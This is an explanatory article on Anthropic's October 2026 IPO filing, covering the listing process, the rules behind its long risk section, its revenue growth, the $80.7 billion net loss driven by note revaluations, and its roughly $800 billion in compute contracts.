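# Anthropic's October 2026 IPO filing: its finances, its risk warnings and how investors received them

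## What an IPO prospectus is and how Anthropic came to file one

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. Seven people founded it in 2021, and two of them, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, run it as chief executive and president. Its main product is Claude, a family of AI models that individuals use as a chatbot and businesses build into their own software. Demand for Claude rose steeply in 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported that revenue in the first half of the year was about 13.5 times revenue in the same months of 2025, and that the company had 5,300 employees at the end of September.

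On 26 October 2026 Anthropic made public its S-1, the registration statement that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public. Most of an S-1 consists of the prospectus, which describes the business, its accounts, the terms of the offer and the risks of investing. Until then, outsiders knew about Anthropic's finances mainly from leaks and its pitches to investors. The S-1 was the first detailed account for which the company was legally responsible.

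Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance a stated public purpose, the financial interests of stockholders and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, written in June, cited the company's public benefit status as a reason some investors might pay less for the stock.

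Anthropic spends much of its money on compute, meaning the chips, servers and cloud capacity that train and run AI models. Many of its warnings concern misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developer did not intend.

### How a US listing proceeds

A large company usually starts by privately sending the SEC a draft of its S-1. The agency's staff reply with comments, and the company responds with revised drafts. The JOBS Act provides for confidential review of "emerging growth companies", generally those with less than $1.235 billion in revenue. Anthropic was far too big to qualify, but the SEC's staff offer larger companies a similar private review. In return, the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* requires the company to publish both the registration statement and the earlier drafts at least 15 days before any road show, the round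 of presentations to investors. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm whose lawyers appear on the cover of Anthropic's S-1, confirmed in a 2025 update that the 15-day rule still applied. A public filing on 26 October therefore allowed a road show from about 10 November.

According to the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin*, the agency's staff review a prospectus for disclosure that breaks SEC rules or accounting standards, or that is seriously unclear or incomplete. They do not judge whether the shares are a good investment or guarantee that the prospectus is accurate. Anthropic's cover page carries the standard notice that anyone who claims the SEC has approved the shares commits a crime. The SEC publishes the staff's comment letters at least 20 business days after it clears the offering. For a company that listed in mid-November, the public cannot read what the SEC asked about its risk warnings before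 mid-December.

The first public S-1 normally omits the price and the number of shares. The company adds them in amendments, labelled S-1/A, so readers have to check which version a figure comes from. Anthropic's October filing contained accounts only up to 30 June, and some critics accused the company of hiding its third-quarter results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought this unfair because 26 days after the end of a quarter is too soon to have accounts ready to S-1 standard, and he expected the figures in the next amendment. They came within days. By 3 November, Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, had reported on an amended filing with third-quarter results and new text on AI safety.

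A later amendment gives a price range. The company's executives and its underwriters, the investment banks that manage and sell the offering, present it to large investors in a series of meetings called the road show. The banks record how many shares each investor would buy, and at what price, in an order book. The company may sell shares only after the SEC declares the registration statement "effective", which it does when its staff have no further comments. The company and the banks then agree on a price. Their interests only partly align, because the banks typically earn a percentage of the proceeds and so gain from a high price, but they also have to sell every share, to clients who want a low one. According to Free Writings' *What's the Deal?* (2022), pricing and closing typically come within two weeks of the start of the road show.

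The shares then start trading on the exchange. Most ordinary investors get their first chance to buy then, because underwriters tend to allot most of an IPO to institutions and wealthy clients. The supply of shares is small at first because founders, employees and early backers usually agree to a "lock-up" that stops them from selling, typically for 180 days. An early share price therefore reflects trading in only a fraction of the company's shares.

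### Why companies write risk factors

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's disclosure rules, requires a prospectus to include a risk section. According to FindLaw's *(Item 105) Risk factors*, a company must discuss the material factors that make an investment in it speculative or risky. Each risk needs its own heading, in plain English. The rule discourages listing risks that could apply to any company, and any that are included must go at the end. If the discussion runs past 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages near the front.

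The disclosure rule also requires a company to explain how each risk affects the company itself or its shares, so a passage about danger to humanity must eventually describe a danger to the business. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the warning that such events "could adversely affect our reputation and brand", along with the company's finances. This can sound callous next to a warning about catastrophe, but the rule requires it. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) traces the prospectus to the railway manias, when it arose to protect people buying shares, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus for everybody else. His complaint is really with the form, since an S-1 has no section for harm that doesn't affect shareholders.

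Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, sets the penalty for getting a prospectus wrong. It lets people who acquired the shares sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact or left out one needed to keep it from being misleading. The test applies to the text as it stood when the statement became effective, so Anthropic's liability depends on the final amended version, not the October one. Buyers have to show that they relied on the faulty passage only if they bought after the company published an earnings statement covering at least twelve months from the effective date.

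The directors, the underwriters, the accountants who certified the figures and anyone who signed the document can all be sued. Most of them have a defence if they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the text was true. The company has no such defence, so it can be liable even for an honest mistake.

If a company sells shares at $100 and a buyer sells his at $60 before suing, he can claim up to $40 a share in damages. A second buyer who paid $150 on the open market and also sold at $60 can claim the same $40, because the calculation starts no higher than the offering price. The company can reduce either claim by proving that something other than the misleading text caused part of the fall. Buyers must sue within a year of when they discovered the problem or should have discovered it, and no later than three years after the offering. For shares offered in November 2026, the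 final deadline falls in November 2029, and some of the dangers that Anthropic describes may emerge after that.

These rules encourage lawyers to write longer risk sections, because leaving out a risk that later comes true can cost a great deal, an unnecessary warning costs the company almost nothing, and a buyer who already knew of a problem cannot sue over it. JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, and a senior colleague have criticized risk factors as too long and too defensive, and have floated a standard list of baseline risks or some protection from liability as remedies. Neither change had been made when Anthropic was preparing its draft. In May 2026, *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposals to Expand Emerging Growth Company Accommodations* (Atkins, 2026) still placed the reform of Regulation S-K among future proposals.

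So the fact that the S-1 lists a risk is weak evidence that Anthropic's managers think it likely. Specific admissions deserve more weight. A cautious lawyer will add a sentence saying that customers might misuse a product. But Nolan also found an estimate in the filing that customers later found to be breaking the usage rules supplied 5% to 7% of the year's revenue. A lawyer has less reason to include a figure like that unless the company believes investors need it. The warnings are also part of the registration statement, so investors can sue over a warning that misstates the facts, as they can over any other false passage.

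U.S. law protects listed companies from some lawsuits over statements about the future, but the protection does not cover IPOs. Under the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, a company can defeat a private lawsuit over a forecast or plan that turns out wrong if it labelled the statement as forward-looking and attached meaningful warnings. It is also protected if the plaintiff fails to prove that the people responsible knew the statement was false. Anthropic could not use this safe harbor in its prospectus because the law covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, and it also expressly excludes statements "made in connection with an initial public offering". Once listed, Anthropic can claim the protection for its later reports.

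A company going public can still defend a forecast under an older doctrine, developed by judges, called "bespeaks caution". Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) explains that the defense requires enough cautionary language alongside the forecast and no intent to deceive, although the exact standard differs between federal appeals courts. This gives the company one more reason to write long warnings, and a reason to keep its forecasts private. The law professor Amanda Rose told the SEC in a comment letter that the IPO exclusion prevents nearly all public disclosure of management's projections, to the detriment of reasonable investors. If she is right, buyers of shares in a company like Anthropic, whose value depends almost entirely on its future, get a long account of what might go wrong and little about what management expects to earn.

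### From the May funding round to the October filing

In late May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion. That figure includes the new money, so the investors valued the existing business at $900 billion. Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) that the round valued Anthropic above its longtime rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for the first time.

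The following week, on 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. The notice was a few sentences long, gave no price or share count, and did not commit the company to going public. Anthropic wrote that the submission provided "the option to go public" once the SEC had finished its review. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company and the owner of the AI developer xAI, went public in June. Axios calculated that Anthropic could list by mid-August if it moved as fast, but Anthropic took longer.

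Reuters reviewed a copy of the confidential draft in late September and published parts of it. The Straits Times ran the report on 29 September as *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic declined to comment. Reuters counted roughly 80 pages of risk factors in a main body of 261 pages (about 31%), compared with 48 pages on the business itself. That is a much larger share than in SpaceX's prospectus, where risk factors took up about 38 of 277 pages (14%), though page counts are a crude measure and the two companies do different things.

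Anthropic filed publicly for an IPO on Monday 26 October. It would be the first standalone company at the forefront of AI development to list its shares, according to *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (AFP, in Deccan Chronicle, 2026). OpenAI had already postponed its own listing until 2027. SpaceX's shares had fallen sharply after a strong start, which gave investors reason to examine the next large AI offering more carefully.

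### The document

The public S-1 is more than 300 pages long. The risk factors begin on page 26 and take up about 94 pages. Chakravorti counted 69,800 words in them, which is as long as a book. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, found much of it boilerplate and many passages repeated several times, though he thought the important parts were worth close attention. The tone varies considerably between sections. Anthropic writes of helping to "bring forth an age of miracles" and ranks AI's effect above that of electricity and the internet, but it also warns of catastrophic or existential risks to humanity.

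On the prospectus cover, Anthropic offers Class A common stock, which carries one vote a share, although its founders and a trust that elects most of the board control the company. Anthropic applied to list the shares on the Nasdaq Global Select Market under the symbol "ANT". Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley lead the underwriters. Some existing stockholders are also selling shares, and they will receive the money from those sales instead of Anthropic. Including existing shares is a little unusual, because most large IPOs contain only new ones, according to the SEC's bulletin.

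The cover of the October version has blank spaces where the number of shares, the price range and the proceeds should be. Nolan summarised press reports from the preceding weeks that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, roughly one and a half to two times what private investors had agreed to in May.

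## Revenue growth and the $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). In the first half of 2026 revenue reached $16.3 billion, more than three times the total for 2025. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for those six months, which Nolan ranks among the largest half-year losses recorded by any company. Most of the loss comes from how accountants treat a type of debt that converts into shares. The company's running costs exceeded its revenue by less than $700 million.

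### Seven quarters of revenue

The quarterly figures come from several sources. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives $376 million for the first quarter of 2025, the earliest in the S-1's series. The figure for the second quarter of 2025 comes from investor documents that Fortune (2026) described in August, and Rijo took the third-quarter figure from the amended S-1. Sacra, a research firm, gives the 2026 quarters and the 2025 total in *Anthropic*, its profile of the company. Subtracting the first three quarters of 2025 from that total leaves about $2.04 billion for the fourth.

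| Quarter | Revenue | Change from the quarter before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q1 2025 | $376 million | |
| Q2 2025 | $787 million | +109% |
| Q3 2025 | $1,382 million | +76% |
| Q4 2025 | about $2,040 million | +48% |
| Q1 2026 | $4,731 million | +132% |
| Q2 2026 | $11,555 million | +144% |
| Q3 2026 | $16,956 million | +47% |

Revenue growth slowed through 2025, then revenue more than doubled in each of the first two quarters of 2026 before growth slowed again in the third. Parekh credits the surge to Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software, and to Claude Cowork, which does other office work. Percentage growth in the third quarter was similar to that in the last quarter of 2025, just before the surge. But the dollar increase in quarterly revenue shrank for the first time in the series, from $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third.

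Before the S-1, outsiders mostly had to rely on Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which takes sales over a short recent period and scales them up to a full year. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists run-rates of $14 billion in February 2026, $19 billion in March, $30 billion in April and more than $47 billion at the time of the May funding round. The accounts in the S-1 show second-quarter revenue of $11.555 billion, or $46.2 billion annualized, which is close to the May figure. The two should be close if sales climbed steadily, because May is the middle month of the quarter. First-quarter revenue annualizes to $18.9 billion, which is within the range Anthropic announced between February and April.

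So the run-rates agree with the accounts, but they are easy to misread. A run-rate of $47 billion doesn't mean that customers had paid or promised to pay $47 billion. Anthropic's actual revenue in the twelve months to the end of June was about $19.7 billion.

Futurum Group also raised the question of gross and net revenue reporting. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud service, the cloud company usually keeps a share of the payment. A seller that reports gross counts the whole payment as revenue and the cloud company's share as a cost, while one that reports net counts only what it receives. The profit is the same either way, but gross reporting makes revenue higher and profit margins lower. Because a large part of Anthropic's sales go through these services, anyone comparing its revenue with another AI company's needs to know which method each uses.

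### From revenue to the net loss

Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, breaks down most of the costs for the first half of 2026. With Parekh's figure for note purchase agreements and Sacra's for convertible notes, the path from revenue to the net loss looks like this:

| Item, first half of 2026 | $ billion |
| --- | --- |
| Revenue | 16.29 |
| Compute and infrastructure | −8.95 |
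| Sales, marketing and partnerships | −3.17 |
| Personnel | −3.15 |
| Other operating costs | about −1.7 |
| **Operating loss** | **−0.69** |
| Revaluation of convertible notes and similar instruments | −72.39 |
| Charges on note purchase agreements | about −8.8 |
| Remaining items | about +1.1 |
| **Net loss** | **−80.75** |

The table shows operating costs of about $17 billion against revenue of $16.3 billion. A year earlier, the operating loss was $2.1 billion on revenue of $1.16 billion.

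Nearly everything below that line is revaluation. The $72.4 billion concerns notes Anthropic had already issued, and the $8.8 billion concerns note purchase agreements, under which an investor commits to buy notes later on terms fixed in advance. If Anthropic's value rises before the sale, the company has promised to hand over something worth more than the cash it will receive, and it records the difference as an expense. Franzen finds a slightly smaller figure, $8.72 billion, in the cash-flow statement.

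The operating loss and the two revaluation charges total about $81.9 billion, roughly $1.1 billion more than the net loss, so Anthropic must have had about that much net income from other sources. Neither Franzen nor Parekh itemizes this income, but it most likely came from interest on the company's cash. Anthropic raised $110.8 billion during the half-year, more than half of it in the round it announced on 28 May, and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. An average balance of $55 billion earning 4% a year would yield $1.1 billion in six months. Anthropic may have earned somewhat more interest than that, because the $1.1 billion is what remained after any tax and the interest it paid on its own debts.

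### Why a rising valuation becomes a loss

A convertible note can produce a loss at a company that is doing well. In an invented example, a start-up borrows $10 million and gives the lender a note that can convert into one million shares, worth $10 each at the time. A year later, new investors pay $30 a share. The lender could now exchange the note for shares worth $30 million, so the note is worth at least that much.

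If the start-up carries its notes at fair value, an estimate of what they would sell for today, it has to raise the debt on its balance sheet from $10 million to $30 million and record the extra $20 million as a loss on its income statement. It hasn't paid out any cash. If the share price later fell to $20, the start-up would record a $10 million gain, probably in a bad year for the business. When the lender converts, the start-up issues a million shares and the debt disappears, again without any cash being paid.

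Existing shareholders do bear a cost, because they gave up a million shares at $10 that would now sell for $30. They would have borne the same cost if the start-up had sold a million ordinary shares at $10, but its accounts would then have shown no loss. The size of the charge depends on the legal form in which a company raised its money and on how far its value has risen since.

According to Sacra, investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025, $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May. The effect of its rising value was already visible in the 2025 accounts, which showed a net loss of $41.97 billion against an operating loss of $8.06 billion (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss*).

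Some of Anthropic's investors recorded gains from the same rise. *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes a quarterly report in which Amazon, a large shareholder and supplier, raised the value of its Anthropic preferred stock by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI's accounts have a similar gap between net and operating losses. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts its 2025 net loss at $60.4 billion and its operating loss at $20.92 billion, on revenue of $13.07 billion. Anthropic's operating loss that year was about $1.76 per dollar of revenue, slightly worse than OpenAI's $1.60. Anthropic came close to covering its costs only in 2026.

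Mowshowitz excludes the revaluation charge because he considers the notes in effect already converted. That seems right as a description of the business, since noteholders have little reason to ask for their money back when the shares are worth several times as much. Anthropic's cash holdings are also consistent with his view. The company had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.7 billion of it at the end of June, so it cannot have lost anywhere near $80.7 billion in cash. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, found that outside banking, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had larger cash reserves.

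The charges stop once the notes become shares. Any notes still outstanding when Anthropic priced its offering on 18 November would add one more gain or loss to its fourth-quarter accounts.

### Four ways to measure the result

Anthropic's 2026 result is a loss of $104 billion or a surplus of $6.6 billion, depending on the measure. The nine-month figures come from the amended S-1 of 2 November. The nine-month figure for adjusted operating income is approximate because it adds the first half's $1.62 billion to a third-quarter amount calculated from a rounded margin.

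| Measure | First half of 2026 | First nine months of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Net loss | −$80.7 billion | −$104.0 billion |
| Operating loss | −$0.69 billion | −$1.26 billion |
| Adjusted operating income | +$1.62 billion | about +$4.2 billion |
| Operating cash flow | +$3.93 billion | +$6.6 billion |

The net loss follows standard accounting rules and leaves nothing out, which is normally a strength. Here the revaluations far outweigh everything else in it, so it shows how much the holders of Anthropic's notes gained but very little about whether selling access to Claude is profitable.

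The operating loss is a better guide to that. It also follows standard accounting rules, and it includes research, salaries and the shares employees receive as part of their pay. The half-year loss of $693 million combines a loss of about $1.67 billion in the first quarter with a profit of $974 million in the second. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) points out that the second quarter was the only profitable one of the last seven.

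The operating figures don't show whether Anthropic makes money serving its current customers. The compute line combines the cost of answering customers' requests with the cost of training new models, and Sacra warns that comparing revenue with that line does not establish a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. If serving customers is very profitable, Anthropic could in principle cut back on training and earn a great deal for a while, but if it isn't, growth alone will not end the company's losses.

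Adjusted operating income is Anthropic's own measure. It excludes stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions, which together came to about $2.3 billion in the first half. Excluding the contributions is reasonable because they can vary widely between quarters. The case for excluding stock-based pay is weaker, since employees would presumably want more cash if they received no shares, and the shares they receive reduce everyone else's stake in the company. The measure is more useful for following a trend. As a share of revenue, it rose from −159% in the first half of 2025 to −13% in the first quarter of 2026 and 19% in the second.

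Operating cash flow is the cash a company receives from its business minus the cash it spends running it. Anthropic's was positive for the first time in the first half of 2026, after an outflow of $1.5 billion in the same months of 2025. Anthropic attributed part of the improvement to when customers paid and when it paid its suppliers, as Franzen notes. For example, the first-half total is higher if a customer pays in June for work Anthropic will do in August, or if Anthropic pays a supplier's bill in July instead of June. Operating cash flow also excludes spending on buildings and equipment, which will matter more as Anthropic develops its own computing infrastructure.

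None of this amounts to steady profit. Anthropic itself warns in the S-1 that it expects costs to rise and "our losses will continue".

### Who pays Anthropic

Anthropic earns most of its revenue by charging customers for each token, a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes. These usage-based sales made up 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026. Over the first nine months they made up 79%, or $26.3 billion, and subscriptions brought in the other $6.9 billion.

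Usage-based pricing helps explain how revenue grew so quickly. A company that gives Claude a long programming job may use many thousands of times more tokens than somebody asking a question, and its bill rises without a new contract. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% at the end of September, meaning that customers it had a year earlier were now spending roughly nine times as much. Total quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold over the year, which suggests that most of the growth came from these existing customers.

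Spending can fall just as easily. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue that it had not yet earned, less than its revenue for the third quarter alone, but its own contracts for computing capacity run for many years. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending on AI models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra. Anthropic sells to many similar software companies, and each new product it builds for end users risks turning some of them into rivals.

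Large businesses supply most of the money:

- About 250 customers each brought in at least $10 million in the twelve months to 30 September, and more than 1,900 brought in at least $1 million.
- More than 11,900 customers brought in at least $100,000 each. Together they accounted for $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue over those twelve months.
- About 40 million smaller customers supplied the remaining 26%.

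Almazora adds that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, are in the group paying at least $100,000.

The five largest customers accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none exceeded 10%. Their share appears to be falling. It was 21% in the third quarter, and the nine-month average implies about 29% in the first half. That estimate is rough because the percentages are rounded and the five largest customers may have changed during the year. Even at 21%, losing one or two of them would be enough to turn a modest profit into a loss. Some revenue also came from customers Anthropic later found to be breaking its rules, and it loses that revenue when it enforces the rules.

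Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Nolan. In these online stores, businesses can add Claude to the cloud services they already buy, often under an existing contract. This gives Anthropic access to customers it would otherwise have to win one at a time. But all three companies also sell AI models or products that compete with Claude, and they control how prominently their stores display it. This dependence differs from the kind measured by the top-five figure, because thousands of separate businesses may buy through one marketplace. Revenue can be spread across many customers while much of it still depends on three companies' terms.

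### The third quarter

Anthropic filed its October S-1 too soon after the end of September to include third-quarter accounts. It had already shown investors the main number, so it probably wasn't hiding the results. In mid-October the press reported third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter, and an adjusted operating margin of 11%.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, replaced the half-year accounts with unaudited nine-month accounts. The final figures were slightly better than the preview. Revenue was $16.96 billion, up 47%, and the adjusted margin was 15%, still below the second quarter's 19%. The amendment also filled in the total for computing contracts.

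Costs grew faster than revenue in the third quarter. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, turning the second quarter's $974 million profit into a $567 million operating loss. Anthropic attributed this mainly to $5.0 billion spent on compute under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones, and $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' charitable donations.

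Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so its return to a loss partly reflects when it recorded the donations. The compute bill is more worrying because it also lowered the adjusted margin, which excludes the donations. Anthropic expects cheaper long-term capacity to replace the short-term contracts as new data centers open, so whether margins recover depends partly on construction schedules.

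The net loss for the quarter was $23.3 billion, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Revaluation of notes and similar instruments accounted for $21.9 billion of it, and also contributed to the loss in the first half.

Anthropic estimated that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. This explains only a small part of the slowdown in revenue growth, since adding the money back would raise growth from 47% to about 52%, still far below the previous quarter's 144%. Mowshowitz gives more weight to the products, writing that users disliked several of Anthropic's models in this period, that its Fable model had problems over data retention, and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that demand is usually weak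 in the summer, and he expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter.

Williams also considers a worse possibility for Anthropic, that demand for Claude Code and its other products is nearing saturation. The company would then struggle to pay for the computing capacity it has ordered. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because customers who left for a better model may return when Anthropic releases a stronger one, but customers who already have all the AI they can use will buy little more, if any.

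The first evidence from the fourth quarter favors Mowshowitz. The 2 November amendment left the end-of-October run-rate blank. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reported on 10 November that a later filing put it at about $81 billion. That is about a fifth higher than the third quarter's average pace, which was equivalent to $67.8 billion a year. If sales grew no further, fourth-quarter revenue would be about $20 billion.

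Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, describes a one-month surge and notes that Anthropic warns in the same filing that growth could slow sharply. One strong month is weak evidence of lasting growth, particularly when customers can change their spending from day to day. Anthropic says in the S-1 that it does not expect growth to continue at comparable rates, and adds that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all". Many prospectuses include a disclaimer like the one quoted, but the expectation of slower growth is almost certainly correct, because another twelvefold increase would take quarterly revenue above $200 billion.

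## Computing contracts worth about $800 billion

Anthropic rents most of the chips that run Claude, largely under contracts that last five years or more. Press reports on the October S-1 valued these contracts at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's own total, which also includes a small amount of other spending, had reached $900.9 billion by its 10 November amendment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace.

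### The contracts

The terms below come mainly from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the October filing, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), which draws on the amendment of 2 November. The Broadcom figure comes from Parekh.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcom (Google-designed chips) | about $161 billion | five-year leases | Rent for equipment |
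| Google Cloud | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Minimum spend; Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Minimum spend; Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Minimum spend; Anthropic can cancel capacity Microsoft fails to deliver |
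| Google and others (more Google chips) | $125–150 billion, estimated | delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Depends on delivery, deployment and price |

Broadcom, a chip company, supplies Anthropic with TPUs, Google's AI chips. SpaceXAI, the AI subsidiary of SpaceX, rents out Nvidia chips. The Google Cloud minimum was $114.5 billion in the October filing, which many reports round to $115 billion.

Anthropic also has smaller suppliers, and not all of them appear in its prospectus. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, a cloud company, and that only Akamai's filings disclose this. TeraWulf, a data center developer, reported a twenty-year lease in Kentucky.

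The S-1 also describes a single five-year equipment lease with rent of $125.2 billion, before interest. This is almost certainly part of the $161 billion, because that figure also covers five-year equipment leases and the difference of about $36 billion is close to the size of an earlier deal. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financing company with about $35 billion of debt bought Google's chips in that deal and leased them to Anthropic.

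The overlap probably explains why some reports give a total of $750 billion and others $800 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counts at least $475 billion of cloud contracts, and up to $750 billion with chip leases. Adding the $125.2 billion lease and the top estimate of $150 billion for later chips to the $475 billion gives almost exactly $750 billion. Replacing the $125.2 billion with the full $161 billion of leases gives $786 billion, close to the $800 billion that Parekh and Mowshowitz report. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a range of $542 billion to $567 billion, which apparently leaves out the leases.

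Anthropic's own total is higher because it includes all the company's signed contracts, even small ones. But Anthropic's table of obligations leaves out the chips for 2028 to 2031, which would bring the total above $1 trillion.

Anthropic may not have to pay all of this. The SpaceXAI contracts are the clearest example. Anthropic will pay $3.1 billion a month under them once SpaceXAI delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. The periods in which neither side can cancel end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would pay at most about $22 billion from December onwards, a small part of the $120.5 billion. But SpaceXAI has the same right to cancel, so Anthropic cannot count on keeping the capacity.

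AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) tracked $671.5 billion of Anthropic's contracts and classed $441.7 billion as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. OpenAI's contracts came to $730.4 billion, mostly with no disclosed cancellation terms, so outsiders can't tell which company has more freedom to cut back.

### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

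Under a minimum-spend contract, if Anthropic promised a cloud company $10 billion and used only $7 billion of capacity, it would still owe the other $3 billion. Anthropic can end its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. It has no right to end them if demand for Claude falls.

Anthropic's customers have far more freedom than it does, and many can end their contracts with little or no notice. Even if all $13.8 billion of the company's contracted future revenue arrived in the year after September, it would cover only about a fifth of the $70.7 billion due in that year. Anthropic is trying to narrow the gap by offering lower prices to businesses that commit to minimum spending over several years. That makes revenue more predictable but reduces what the company earns on each token.

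Anthropic warns in its S-1, Franzen notes, that failing to meet certain obligations could trigger defaults under other agreements and cause it to lose access to essential resources. Under such a term, known as a cross-default clause, if Anthropic fell behind on one chip lease, a lender it had always paid on time could also declare a default and demand its money early. A supplier with a similar clause might cut off capacity, which would leave Anthropic with less to sell and make the next payment harder.

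Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found large parts of the published contracts blacked out, including chip prices and the revenue targets Anthropic must meet to draw money from Google. SEC rules allow this for confidential details that a company considers immaterial. But without the revenue targets, investors cannot work out how large a slowdown would cut off Google's money.

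### The danger of buying too little

Anthropic also disclosed that it had at times sought more computing capacity than cloud providers would supply, and warned that its contracts do not guarantee it will get capacity when it wants it. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes how the company rushed to secure capacity after unexpected demand for Claude Code and Cowork.

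Anthropic had to cover the shortage with short-term contracts, and their cost led to its third-quarter operating loss. A company that turns customers away can also lose them to a rival.

Dario Amodei said at the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that Anthropic has to order computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will bring in. The company loses customers if it orders too little and may be unable to pay if it orders too much. He said it planned around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thought possible, so that it could still meet its obligations if demand was weaker than expected.

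If the forecasts are sound, a plan like that falls short of demand about nine times in ten. A shortage was the likely result of caution, so the one in 2026 doesn't show that Anthropic planned badly, although demand seems to have far exceeded the company's expectations. It is harder to tell whether the contracts Anthropic has signed since are equally cautious, because that depends on its private forecasts for the late 2020s.

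### What Anthropic has spent so far

Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Because revenue rose much faster, compute spending per dollar of revenue fell from $2.51 in the first quarter of 2025 to about $0.71 in the first quarter of 2026 and $0.48 in the second. It then rose to $0.58 in the third quarter, when Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute.

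Anthropic attributed the long fall in computing costs as a share of sales to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had ordered in advance. Some of the improvement could reverse if sales fell, because the fixed part of the bill would be spread over less revenue.

Kahn puts Anthropic's cost of revenue, meaning the cost of the tokens it served to customers, at $2.4 billion in the first half. That is 15 cents per dollar of revenue, down from about 88 cents a year earlier. If all of that $2.4 billion was compute, the remaining $6.5 billion or so, nearly three quarters of the compute bill, went mainly to training and research.

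Kahn also reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. That is more than the company spent on computing in total, so the description must be wrong. The figure probably covers all research and development spending, including researchers' pay.

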